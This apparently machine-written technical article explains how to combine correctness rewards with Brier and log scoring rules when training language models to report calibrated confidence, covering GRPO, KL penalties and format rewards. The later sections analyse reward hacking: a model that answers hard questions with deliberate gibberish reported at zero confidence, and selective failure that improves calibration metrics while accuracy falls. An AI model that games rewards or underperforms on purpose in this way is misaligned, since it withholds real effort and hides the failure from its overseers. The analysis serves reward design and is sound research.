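# When adding reward terms together preserves or breaks incentives for truthful probability reports

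## Scoring rules, task rewards and what it means to add them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a program or a second model assigns the answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. For problems with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some developers also want the model to state an accurate probability of being right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it labels "70 percent" are right. The 1-or-0 reward does not depend on the stated probability, so the natural fix is to add a second term that does. Whether the sum then favours accurate probabilities, and still favours right answers, depends on how the two terms interact.

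### The correctness reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls the reward of 1 or 0 the binary correctness reward and objects that it encourages guessing. The model gets 1 for a right answer, even a lucky guess, and 0 for either a wrong answer or declining to answer. Guessing therefore never earns less than declining and sometimes earns more.

The same reward also reduces how much the model's answers vary over repeated attempts, which is a less direct sign of doubt. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, right with chances 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives the likelier one in a fraction f of its attempts. Its expected reward is 0.7f + 0.3(1 − f), which is highest at f = 1. Training therefore pushes the model to give the same answer every time, and its answers then no longer show that the odds were 70–30. *SanSi* (2026) makes the same point about a model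 that chooses among listed options, where the expected reward is highest when the model puts all the probability on one option.

Rewards commonly combine several terms. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a reward that combined a check of the answer with a check of the output's format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Unlike a format term, a confidence term depends on whether the answer is right, so it can change which answer gets the highest reward.

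Some notation is needed to say when that happens. The model gives an answer y and a report q, its stated probability that y is right. The outcome c is 1 if y is right and 0 if not, and p is the true chance that c is 1. The word "chance" needs some care, because once the model has given y the answer key settles the matter. Damani and colleagues take p to reflect the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and limited computation. In practice one can think of it as the share of right answers among cases that look alike to the model. The basic composite reward is then

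R = λc + kS(q,c),

where S(q,c) is a score for the report, λ is the weight on task success and k is the weight on the score.

### Scores that favour the true probability

A scoring rule S(q,c) pays for a report q once the outcome c is known. If the true chance is p, the expected score is pS(q,1) + (1 − p)S(q,0). The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Two strictly proper rules account for most of the work on language models:

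- Brier score: S(q,c) = −(q − c)².
- Log score: S(q,c) = ln q if the answer is right, and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong.

The table gives expected scores for four possible reports when p = 0.7. It also includes a linear rule, which gives a score of q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one.

| Report q | Brier | Log | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
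| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

If the truthful report is p = 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 do equally badly under the Brier score because both are 0.2 away from p. The expected Brier score for a report q is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², so the report affects only the second term, which is the penalty for misreporting. Under the log score, overstating p = 0.7 lowers the expected score more than understating it by the same amount, and a report of certainty that turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty.

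Under the linear rule, the best report is 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses it as an example of an intuitively appealing rule that is not proper.

The theory began with weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Good proposed the log score in 1952, and John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. Conventions still vary. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward to maximize, while most recent papers flip the sign and minimize it. Gneiting and Raftery also sum the squared error over both possible outcomes, which makes their Brier score twice as large as the one above. This factor of two doesn't affect the incentive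 for honesty, but it matters when comparing the weights λ and k across papers.

### The Savage representation

The expected score of an honest report is G(p) = pS(p,1) + (1 − p)S(p,0). For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), and for the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Both curves are U-shaped, equal to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and lowest at p = ½.

The U shape is no accident. Hold the report fixed at some q and let the true chance p vary. The expected score is then a straight line in p, running from S(q,0) at the left end to S(q,1) at the right end. Every possible report has its own line. Under a proper rule the honest report does at least as well as any other, so at each p the curve G is the highest of all these lines, and the highest of a family of straight lines is always convex. The line for report q meets the curve at p = q and never rises above it, so it is the tangent there.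 Reading off the two ends of the tangent gives the score:

S(q,1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q,0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

This is called the Savage representation, after Leonard Savage's 1971 paper. For the Brier score at q = 0.9, the curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8. The tangent there falls to −0.25 at p = 0.7, which matches the figure in the table. The curve is at −0.21 at p = 0.7, so reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.04.

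The converse also holds, so one can design a proper score by choosing a convex function G. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every convex G yields a proper rule through these two formulas, apart from technical conditions on infinite values, and that a strictly convex G yields a strictly proper one.

Differentiating the two formulas produces a simpler pair:

S′(q,1) = (1 − q)w(q)

S′(q,0) = −q w(q)

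Here w(q) is G″(q), the curvature of G at q, which is non-negative because G is convex. A differentiable rule is proper exactly when its slopes have this form for some non-negative w. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) credits this condition to Shuford and colleagues in the 1960s, and states it for losses, so the signs are reversed. The Brier score has w = 2 everywhere, and the log score has w = 1/(q(1 − q)).

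One can read the pair of formulas as a bet. At a report of 0.7, raising the report slightly gains 0.3w per unit if the answer is right and loses 0.7w per unit if it is wrong. This bet is fair only when the chance of being right is 0.7. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) derives the formulas from the same condition, that the expected score has zero slope at q = p. Because this must hold for every p, it fixes the ratio of the two slopes. In general, the expected score changes with the report at the rate (p − q)w(q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it.

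The weight w(q) sets how strongly the score rewards moving a report of q toward the forecaster's true belief. Gneiting and Raftery, following Schervish, also interpret it in terms of decisions. If someone will act only when the chance of success exceeds a threshold q, then w(q) is the importance the rule gives to getting that decision right. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts much more weight on those near 0 and 1.

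### From a reward to an update

Everything so far concerns expected scores, but a training run supplies only single answers, each with c equal to 1 or 0. An algorithm has to use these answers to update the model's parameters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a loop in which the policy (the model being trained) generates responses to a batch of prompts, a reward function scores them, and the optimizer takes a gradient step.

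For each sampled response, a policy-gradient method computes the direction in parameter space that would make the response more probable and multiplies that direction by a number. It then adds up the results to get the update step. If the number is the reward, the average step follows the gradient of expected reward.

Raw rewards make the training steps noisy, though. If every reward is positive, every sampled response is pushed up, and the model improves only because some pushes are larger than others. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt. This leaves the average step unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored, because response probabilities must sum to 1 and a uniform push on all of them cancels out. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, which is positive for responses that score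 better than expected and negative for those that score worse.

The main algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, set out. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a separate value model to predict the reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the mean of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also samples a group, but subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

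A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory, which is much of GRPO's appeal. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are equal.

A group of four shows how this works with a composite reward. Let λ = k = 1, let S be the Brier score, and suppose the four responses to one prompt come out like this:

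| Response | Outcome c | Report q | Reward R | R minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.715 | 1.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.565 | 0.84 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.915 | −1.36 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.365 | −0.54 |

GRPO pushes down Response C, which is wrong and confident, most strongly. Response D is also wrong, but its report is suitably doubtful, and GRPO pushes it down less than half as strongly. Because GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a response, it discourages D's doubtful report along with its wrong answer. The separate effects on answers and reports emerge only over many groups.

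GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can shift the model's probabilities, and it penalizes drift from a reference model. The limit, called clipping, changes the update but not the reward. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping did not harm calibration in their experiments.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified biases in the averaging and scaling steps, which divide by the length of the response and by the standard deviation. Its corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage matches RLOO's up to a constant factor, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows, so on average the step points along the true gradient of expected reward. With that division, the step no longer follows this gradient on average, and Bereket and Leskovec traced overconfident reports to it. A strictly proper score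 therefore doesn't guarantee truthful reports by itself, because the target of the report, meaning the value of q that an update rule pushes towards, can differ from p even when the reward's own optimum is p.

### Two incentives

A composite reward has two jobs, and it helps to state them separately.

- Honest-report incentive: for any fixed answer, the expected total reward is highest at q = p.
- Best-effort incentive: when reports are honest, the expected total reward rises with p, so the model gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

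Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call these properties Proper Scoring and Best Effort in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Damani and colleagues call them a calibration incentive and a correctness incentive, and prove that a reward that adds correctness to a Brier score has both.

In weather forecasting, a scoring rule that rewards honesty also rewards effort, because forecasters who know more score better and cannot choose the weather. A language model, however, chooses its answer and so influences p, the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose the model is trained on the Brier score alone, with no reward for being right. If its best answer to a hard question has p = 0.4, an honest report scores −0.24 on average. A nonsense answer has p = 0, and an honest report of 0 scores 0. That is also better than the average of −0.09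 for an honest report on an answer with p = 0.9, and only an answer certain to be right scores as well.

This is deliberate failure, but the model doesn't have to plan it. If a few sampled responses happen to pair an answer that is almost certain to be wrong with a reported probability near 0, their rewards exceed the group's mean, so their advantages are positive and the update makes such responses more common.

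In the Savage representation, subtracting one formula from the other gives G′(p) = S(p,1) − S(p,0), so honest reward rises with p only where a right answer pays more than a wrong one at the same report. Honesty depends on the slopes of the two payments, and the slope formulas don't determine which payment is higher, so a score can reward honesty without always rewarding success. At a report of 0.2, for example, the Brier score pays −0.64 for a right answer and −0.04 for a wrong one. An honest model whose chance of success is below one half therefore does better by lowering that chance further. The log score has the same defect, and Tan and colleagues class both scores, when used on their own, as open to this kind of gaming.

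Best effort does not guarantee honesty either. Under the correctness reward, the expected reward is p whatever the report, so best effort holds everywhere. The honest report is optimal only because every report earns the same expected reward.

### Measuring accuracy and calibration

Experiments on such rewards mostly use three measures. Accuracy is the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting the reports into bins, usually ten, taking the gap in each bin between the average report and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher report than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half,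 so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

A model can score perfectly on either ECE or AUROC and poorly on the other. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 0.7 has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. A model that reports 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but its ECE is very high if many answers are wrong.

Accuracy can also change ECE on its own. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the correctness reward alone, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and asked it for probabilities only at test time. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7 to 63.0 percent and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. This drop need not mean better calibration, because a model that is right 63 percent of the time and always claims certainty has an ECE of exactly 0.37. The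 trained model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

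## Which added terms leave the honest report optimal when the answer is fixed

Suppose the model has already given its answer, so p is fixed and the model chooses only the report q. A designer adds a term T to a strictly proper score S(q,c). Whether the honest report remains optimal depends on how T varies with the report and the outcome. For now, this setup leaves out models that can change p by choosing their answer and people who can change the outcome by acting on the report.

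### A test for any added term

The sum S + T is itself a payment for a report and an outcome, so it is a scoring rule, and the honest report is optimal for every p exactly when the sum is proper. For smooth terms this gives a short test. The expected value of S is flat at q = p. The expected value of the sum must be flat there too, so T has to satisfy

pT′(p,1) + (1 − p)T′(p,0) = 0 for every p between 0 and 1.

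If T fails this test at some p, then p is no longer the best report there. If T passes, its slopes have the form (1 − q)v(q) and −q v(q), like those of a proper score, except that v may be negative. The sum is still proper as long as v + w is never negative, where w is the curvature of S. For example, the log score minus the Brier score is still proper, because the log score's curvature is at least 4 everywhere and the Brier score's is 2.

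The table applies this to six terms, each added to the Brier score, for p = 0.7.

| Added term T | Varies with | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward λc | outcome | 0.7 |
| Log score | both | 0.7 |
| 1 if the likelier side was right | both | 0.7 |
| Confidence bonus 0.2q | report | 0.8 |
| Half the absolute error, −0.5 times the gap between q and c | both | 0.8 |
| Twice the Brier score, paid only if the answer is right | both | 0.875 |

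### Terms that are safe to add

If an added term T depends only on the outcome, its expected value is pT(1) + (1 − p)T(0), which does not depend on q. The correctness reward λc is one such term. Damani and colleagues use this fact to prove that, for any λ, adding λc to a score leaves the honest report optimal if and only if the score is proper. A penalty on answer length is also harmless here because it is constant when the answer is fixed.

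*The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2007) calls two decision problems equivalent when one loss is a positive multiple of the other plus a function of the outcome. Both problems have the same best report, and the expected penalty for misreporting scales by that multiple. When the answer is fixed, λc in the reward λc + kS depends only on the outcome, so the penalty depends on k and not λ. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.9 when p = 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 at k = 1 and by 0.004 at k = 0.1. Honesty is optimal in both cases, but at k = 0.1 the incentive is tiny compared with a correctness reward that is 0 on some samples and 1 on others.

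Adding a positive multiple of another proper rule also keeps the honest report optimal. No report has a higher expected score than p under either rule, so none does under the sum. If at least one of the rules is strictly proper, every other report has a lower expected score than p under the sum. Gneiting and Raftery state this for any finite sum.

A term that rewards reports for being on the right side of ½ also leaves the honest report optimal. It is 1 if the outcome that the report rated more likely occurs, 0 if it doesn't, and ½ if the report is exactly ½. Unlike λc, this term depends on the report. Its expected value is p for every report above ½ and 1 − p for every report below. No report does better than the honest one, though many do equally well: at p = 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 both have an expected value of 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score and list it as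 proper but not strictly proper. Adding it to the Brier score keeps the honest report uniquely optimal, because the Brier score breaks the ties. The sum gives a larger penalty to reports on the wrong side of ½. When p = 0.55, reports of 0.45 and 0.65 each do 0.01 worse than the honest report under the expected Brier score, but the report of 0.45 also loses 0.10 from the added term.

### Bonuses and penalties on the report alone

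If T depends only on the report, the test reduces to T′(p) = 0 for every p, which holds only if T is constant. Any smooth bonus for confidence, however small, therefore makes the honest report suboptimal for some p. A designer may add such a bonus by accident, for instance by penalizing hedging or by using a reward model that scores confident-sounding text higher.

With a bonus of bq on top of the Brier score, the expected reward is

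−p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + bq,

which is highest at q = p + b/2, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. For b = 0.2, the best report at p = 0.7 is 0.8. Someone who knows b can correct for this by subtracting 0.1, but not near the top of the scale. Every p of 0.9 or more leads to a report of 1, and the differences among those cases are lost. If the score has weight k, the shift is b/(2k), so a larger k reduces the distortion without removing it.

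For a general proper score with curvature w, the best report q satisfies q = p + b/w(q). The log score has high curvature near 0 and 1, so the bonus shifts the report less there. With b = 0.2, the bonus moves the report at p = 0.7 only to about 0.74. Under the log score, the bonus never moves an uncertain model's best report all the way to 1.

A bonus for reports at or above a threshold makes reports bunch at that threshold. Suppose any report of 0.9 or more receives an extra 0.01. At p = 0.85, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.85 raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0025 but adds the 0.01 bonus. The bonus exceeds the added penalty for every p between 0.8 and 0.9, so the best report for all of them is exactly 0.9.

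Adding a term that depends only on the report can also make an improper rule proper. Dawid shows that if a proper score is known except for such a term, properness determines the term up to a constant. In a simple case, one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues analyse is 2 ln(1 + q) − q for a right answer and ln(1 + q) − q for a wrong one. The expected reward is (1 + p) ln(1 + q) − q, which is highest at q = p. Without the −q term, the expected reward would keep rising until q = 1.

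*SanSi* applies a similar correction during training. The model samples an option from its stated probabilities, and its reward is 1 if the option is correct or 0 if not, minus the probability it gave that option. The average push on each option is proportional to the gap between its target and stated probabilities, so the expected update follows the gradient of half the Brier score. Over three training runs, expected calibration error averaged 0.076 with this reward and 0.093 with ordinary supervised training, and accuracy differed by less than a point in each run.

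### Absolute error

A penalty on hedging could be −aq(1 − q), which is largest at q = ½. Adding it to the Brier score moves the best report to ½ + (p − ½)/(1 − a) for a below 1. At a = ½, the best report is twice as far from one half as the belief p, up to the limits of 0 and 1. A belief of 0.7 is then best reported as 0.9, and any belief above 0.75 as 1.

At a = 1 the sum simplifies to something familiar:

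−(q − c)² − q(1 − q) = −|q − c|.

Absolute error is the Brier score plus a hedging penalty strong enough to push every report to 0 or 1. The expected value of −|q − c| changes with q at the constant rate 2p − 1, so the best report is 1 when p is above ½ and 0 when p is below ½. The absolute-error penalty equals the linear rule minus 1, so the linear rule has the same fault.

In general, squared error elicits a mean, while absolute error elicits a median (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015, *Forecaster's Dilemma*). The mean of a 0-or-1 outcome is p, the probability that it equals 1, but its median is 1 whenever p exceeds one half.

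Absolute error is easy to mistake for a term that keeps honest reports optimal, because on any single question the reward is highest when the report matches the outcome. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes adding this term to the reward to guard against inflated confidence, but it would encourage inflation for answers that have a better than even chance of being right. Combining it with a proper score reduces the distortion without removing it. For example, the Brier score plus a times −|q − c| has its optimum at p + a(p − ½). Squaring the gap between report and outcome, instead of taking its absolute value, avoids the problem.

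### Weights that depend on the outcome

A designer who worries about confident errors may decide to triple the score whenever the answer is wrong. More generally, let the reward be w₁S(q,1) for a right answer and w₀S(q,0) for a wrong one, where w₁ and w₀ are positive numbers (unrelated to the curvature w). The expected reward is

pw₁S(q,1) + (1 − p)w₀S(q,0).

Dividing by w₁p + w₀(1 − p), which does not depend on q, turns this into the ordinary expected score for a different chance of success. Because S is proper, the best report equals that other chance:

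target = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

In terms of odds, the weights multiply p/(1 − p) by w₁/w₀.

| True chance p | Target if wrong answers count triple | Target if right answers count triple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The same thing happens when a designer reweights classes to balance a dataset. If only 20 percent of answers are right and each right answer counts four times, the optimal report for a case with p = 0.2 is 0.5. Discarding three quarters of the wrong answers has the same effect. If the weights are fixed and known, one can recover p by dividing the reported odds by w₁/w₀ and converting the result back to a probability. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also acts like a pair of outcome weights, but these weights change as the model changes.

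In the extreme case w₀ = 0, the score counts only when the event happens, and the best report is 1 for any p above 0. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. The public tends to judge forecasters after a catastrophe, so "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody checks the forecast if the predicted disaster never comes, so a false alarm goes unpenalized.

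Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes from a standard normal distribution. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything predictable about each outcome, a second knew only the overall distribution, and an "extremist" shifted the perfect forecast upward by 2.5. The table gives their average log scores, with signs flipped so that higher is better. The last column uses a proper score that emphasizes high outcomes.

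| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the top 5 percent | Proper weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1.22 | −2.30 | −0.164 |
| Overall distribution | −1.42 | −3.03 | −0.204 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 | −2.205 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on the top 5 percent of outcomes alone. This reversal disappears when the perfect forecaster can predict most of the variation in outcomes.

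The score in the last column restores the right order because it evaluates the forecast whatever the outcome. If the outcome is high, it equals the usual log score. If not, it equals the logarithm of the total probability the forecaster gave to outcomes that are not high, which penalizes false alarms. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, found another solution. They start with a score that adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, and they weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes. The working paper *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* gives a general procedure that yields the first kind of score and, only for suitable weights, the second.

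For a single probability, the equivalent is to change the curvature w(q). Taking w(q) = 6q in the slope formulas gives a reward of 3q² − 2q³ − 1 for a right answer and −2q³ for a wrong one. A wrong answer reported as certain now receives −2, while a right answer reported as impossible receives −1. The expected reward changes with q at the rate 6q(p − q), so the honest report is still best, and the heavy penalty for confident errors does not make every report too low.

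It is less clear whether such emphasis helps. Lerch and colleagues found that, in most of their simulations, tests based on weighted proper scores were no better at telling good forecasts from bad ones than tests based on unweighted scores. But they studied these scores for comparing forecasts, not for training a model.

### KL penalties

GRPO penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the trained model's outputs, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to an output. With the answer fixed, the report is the only part of the output that can change this term, although the term's size also depends on the model's current probabilities.

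Let r(q) be the reference model's distribution of reports for the given answer, and let s(q) be the expected score of report q. The training objective is the average of s(q) − β ln(π(q)/r(q)) over reports drawn from π. Its optimum is

π*(q) = r(q) exp(s(q)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out for general rewards, rewrites the objective as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. The first part is constant, and the second is zero only when π = π*. A correctness reward would add λp to s(q) at every q, and this cancels in Z.

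*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. Here, the prior pulls the reports towards itself and away from p.

Suppose the reference model's reports are roughly Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, far enough from 0 and 1 that the limits hardly matter. With k times the Brier score, π* is also Gaussian, and its mean is

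(βm + 2kσ²p) / (β + 2kσ²).

Suppose a reference model reports 0.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the true chance is 0.6 and k = 1.

| β | Mean report | Standard deviation of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

The KL penalty pulls reports toward the reference model's more strongly when the reference model's reports vary less. At β = 0.005, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the mean report from 0.64 to 0.77. An overconfident model that nearly always gives the same number is therefore hard to correct under the penalty.

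Damani and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also set β to 0 when training a language model to forecast news events, but used 0.005 when reproducing an earlier forecasting system. The Gaussian example is only a rough guide to runs with a KL penalty, since training code usually applies the penalty token by token and real reports cluster on round numbers.

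Setting β to 0 removes the bias from the optimum, but training must still reach that optimum. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from confidence values it samples. If it almost never reports 0.6, the score can rarely reward that report.

### Format rewards

A program has to locate a report in the response before scoring it, so training runs often include a reward for correct formatting. Damani and colleagues require the reasoning, answer, uncertainty analysis and confidence to appear in separate tags and in the right order. If every report from 0 to 1 can pass this check, all well-formed responses earn the same format reward, so the honest report remains optimal.

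Ye and colleagues prove a version of this for whole policies. Their format term is zero when the output passes every check and negative otherwise, so the total reward never exceeds the forecasting score. The proof assumes that some policy both maximizes the forecasting score and passes every check. That policy's total reward equals the highest possible forecasting score, so any policy that maximizes the total must also maximize the forecasting score. The assumption is plausible for the checks in *ALPHABET* because an honest forecast can pass all of them. The answer must be valid JSON (a standard data format) with numeric probabilities that sum to between 0.95 and 1.05, and tool calls must use recognized names. Ye and colleagues add that the result covers only the optimum, because the format term still changes the gradients during training.

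A check that treats some reports differently can make the honest report suboptimal. For example, if the parser accepts only multiples of 0.1, the best report under the Brier score is the nearest multiple, so a model with p = 0.74 should report 0.7.

Missing reports are a bigger risk. Suppose a response without a readable report keeps its correctness reward and gets a score of 0. With λ = k = 1, leaving out the report gives an average reward of p, while an honest report gives p − p(1 − p) = p². The model then gains by never stating a probability. An honest report's average Brier score is never below −0.25, so scoring a missing report below −0.25 removes this gain. Ye and colleagues give unusable forecasts the worst possible score, which is −2 in their version of the Brier score.

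### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add rewards for progress in a reinforcement learning task with many steps without changing which policies are optimal. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the potential of the new state minus that of the old one (with the new state's potential multiplied by the discount factor, if the task has one). Over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the final state has potential 0, the added rewards sum to minus the potential of the starting state. The choice of actions can't affect that sum, so the optimal policies stay the same.

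The cancellation allows rewards that would otherwise make a dishonest report optimal. Suppose the state just after the model reports q has potential 0.2q. The model gains 0.2q when it gives the report and loses 0.2q when the episode ends, so the best report under the Brier score remains p. Without the later loss, the best report would be p + 0.1.

Shaping preserves whatever policy was already optimal, so if the original reward is absolute error, the shaped reward still favours reports of 0 and 1. Adding a proper score pulls reports towards p even when the rest of the reward does not. In GRPO, where each whole response gets a single reward, undiscounted shaping has no effect, because it adds the same constant to every response to a prompt and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

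## How much weight task success needs when the model also chooses its answer

Once the model chooses its answer, it can get a perfect Brier or log score on any question by answering with gibberish and reporting a probability of 0 that the answer is correct. The correctness reward λc therefore has to make the total reward for an honest attempt higher than for deliberate failure. Whether it does depends on the size of λ relative to k.

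### The weight condition

An honest report on an answer with chance p earns, on average,

V(p) = λp + kG(p).

The curve of honest scores, G, is U-shaped, and adding λp tilts it upward to the right. Best effort holds everywhere if λ is large enough that the tilted curve never goes down.

By the Savage representation, the slope of G at p is S(p,1) − S(p,0), so

V′(p) = λ + k[S(p,1) − S(p,0)],

and V never falls exactly when

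S(p,0) − S(p,1) ≤ λ/k for every p.

Damani and colleagues state this theorem for k = 1, with S written as a loss. Their proof has sign errors in a few lines and drops λ in the last line, but the condition they state is correct. It requires a right answer to receive at least as much total reward as a wrong answer with the same report.

It is enough to check the condition at p = 0. G is convex, so its slope is lowest there, and if V doesn't fall at p = 0, it doesn't fall anywhere. Tan and colleagues state the condition in this form for a wider class of rewards, in which the reward for correctness can vary with the report. For a score that gives 0 for a perfect report, the condition is that λ must be at least k times the penalty for reporting a right answer as impossible.

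| Score | Penalty for a right answer reported at 0 | Smallest sufficient λ/k |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 |
| Brier summed over both outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| 3q² − 2q³ − 1 if right, −2q³ if wrong | 1 | 1 |
| −2(1 − q)³ if right, 2q³ − 3q² if wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Log | infinite | none |

The third score penalizes a confident error twice as heavily as the Brier score does but needs no more weight on correctness. The fourth is its mirror image, with the heavier penalty on underconfidence, and needs twice as much weight. Damani and colleagues correctly say that a finite λ exists for any bounded proper score. A score with an unlimited penalty for confident errors can also satisfy the condition, as long as its penalty at the low end is finite.

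The second row matters when copying weights from another paper, because "equal weights" with Gneiting and Raftery's version of the Brier score means k = 2 in the notation used here, which is too large for λ = 1. The scale of the correctness reward also matters. A reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one equals 2c − 1, so it counts as λ = 2.

### The Brier score

With λ = 1 and the Brier score, V(p) = (1 − k)p + kp². The table gives V(p) for three values of k, with the log score at k = 1 for comparison.

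| Chance p | Brier, k = 0.5 | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At k = 1, V(p) = p², which rises all the way from 0 to 1. This is the reward that Damani and colleagues trained with. Multiplying out the square gives

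c − (q − c)² = 2qc − q²,

so a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one with the same report. At a report of 0 the two earn the same, which is why k = 1 is the largest safe weight.

The incentive to try is weak on hard questions. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. The correctness reward alone would add 0.1 in both cases. A length penalty is harmless when the answer is fixed, but it can affect how hard the model tries when the model also chooses its answer. If the reasoning that raises p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.05 in length penalties, the model gets a higher expected reward by skipping it. Halving k to 0.5 makes the reasoning worthwhile, because the same improvement in p then adds 0.065. But it also halves the penalty for misreporting, so a report that is off by 0.2 loses 0.02 instead of 0.04.

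At k = 2, V(p) = 2p² − p, which is negative for every p between 0 and ½. In that range, an honest attempt earns less than gibberish with a report of 0.

Suppose half the questions in a dataset have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.4. A model that reports its confidence honestly earns an average of 0.32 if it tries its best on every question, but 0.36 if it deliberately fails the harder half. Failing them lowers accuracy from 65 to 45 percent, yet the usual confidence measures stay the same or improve. ECE is 0 in both cases, the average Brier score improves from −0.165 to −0.045, and AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.95. A developer who watched only those measures would think the training had gone well. Tan and colleagues point out that selective failure on some questions can also escape notice if overall accuracy happens to rise during training.

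### The log score

For the log score,

V′(p) = λ + k ln(p/(1 − p)).

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0, so V always falls at first, whatever the weights. No finite λ/k makes best effort hold for every p. V stops falling and starts to rise at

p = 1/(1 + e^(λ/k)),

which is about 0.27 for equal weights. But V is −0.31 at that point, and it does not climb back to 0 until p is about 0.648. Between 0.27 and 0.648, then, a slightly better answer earns more than a slightly worse one, and certain failure earns more than either.

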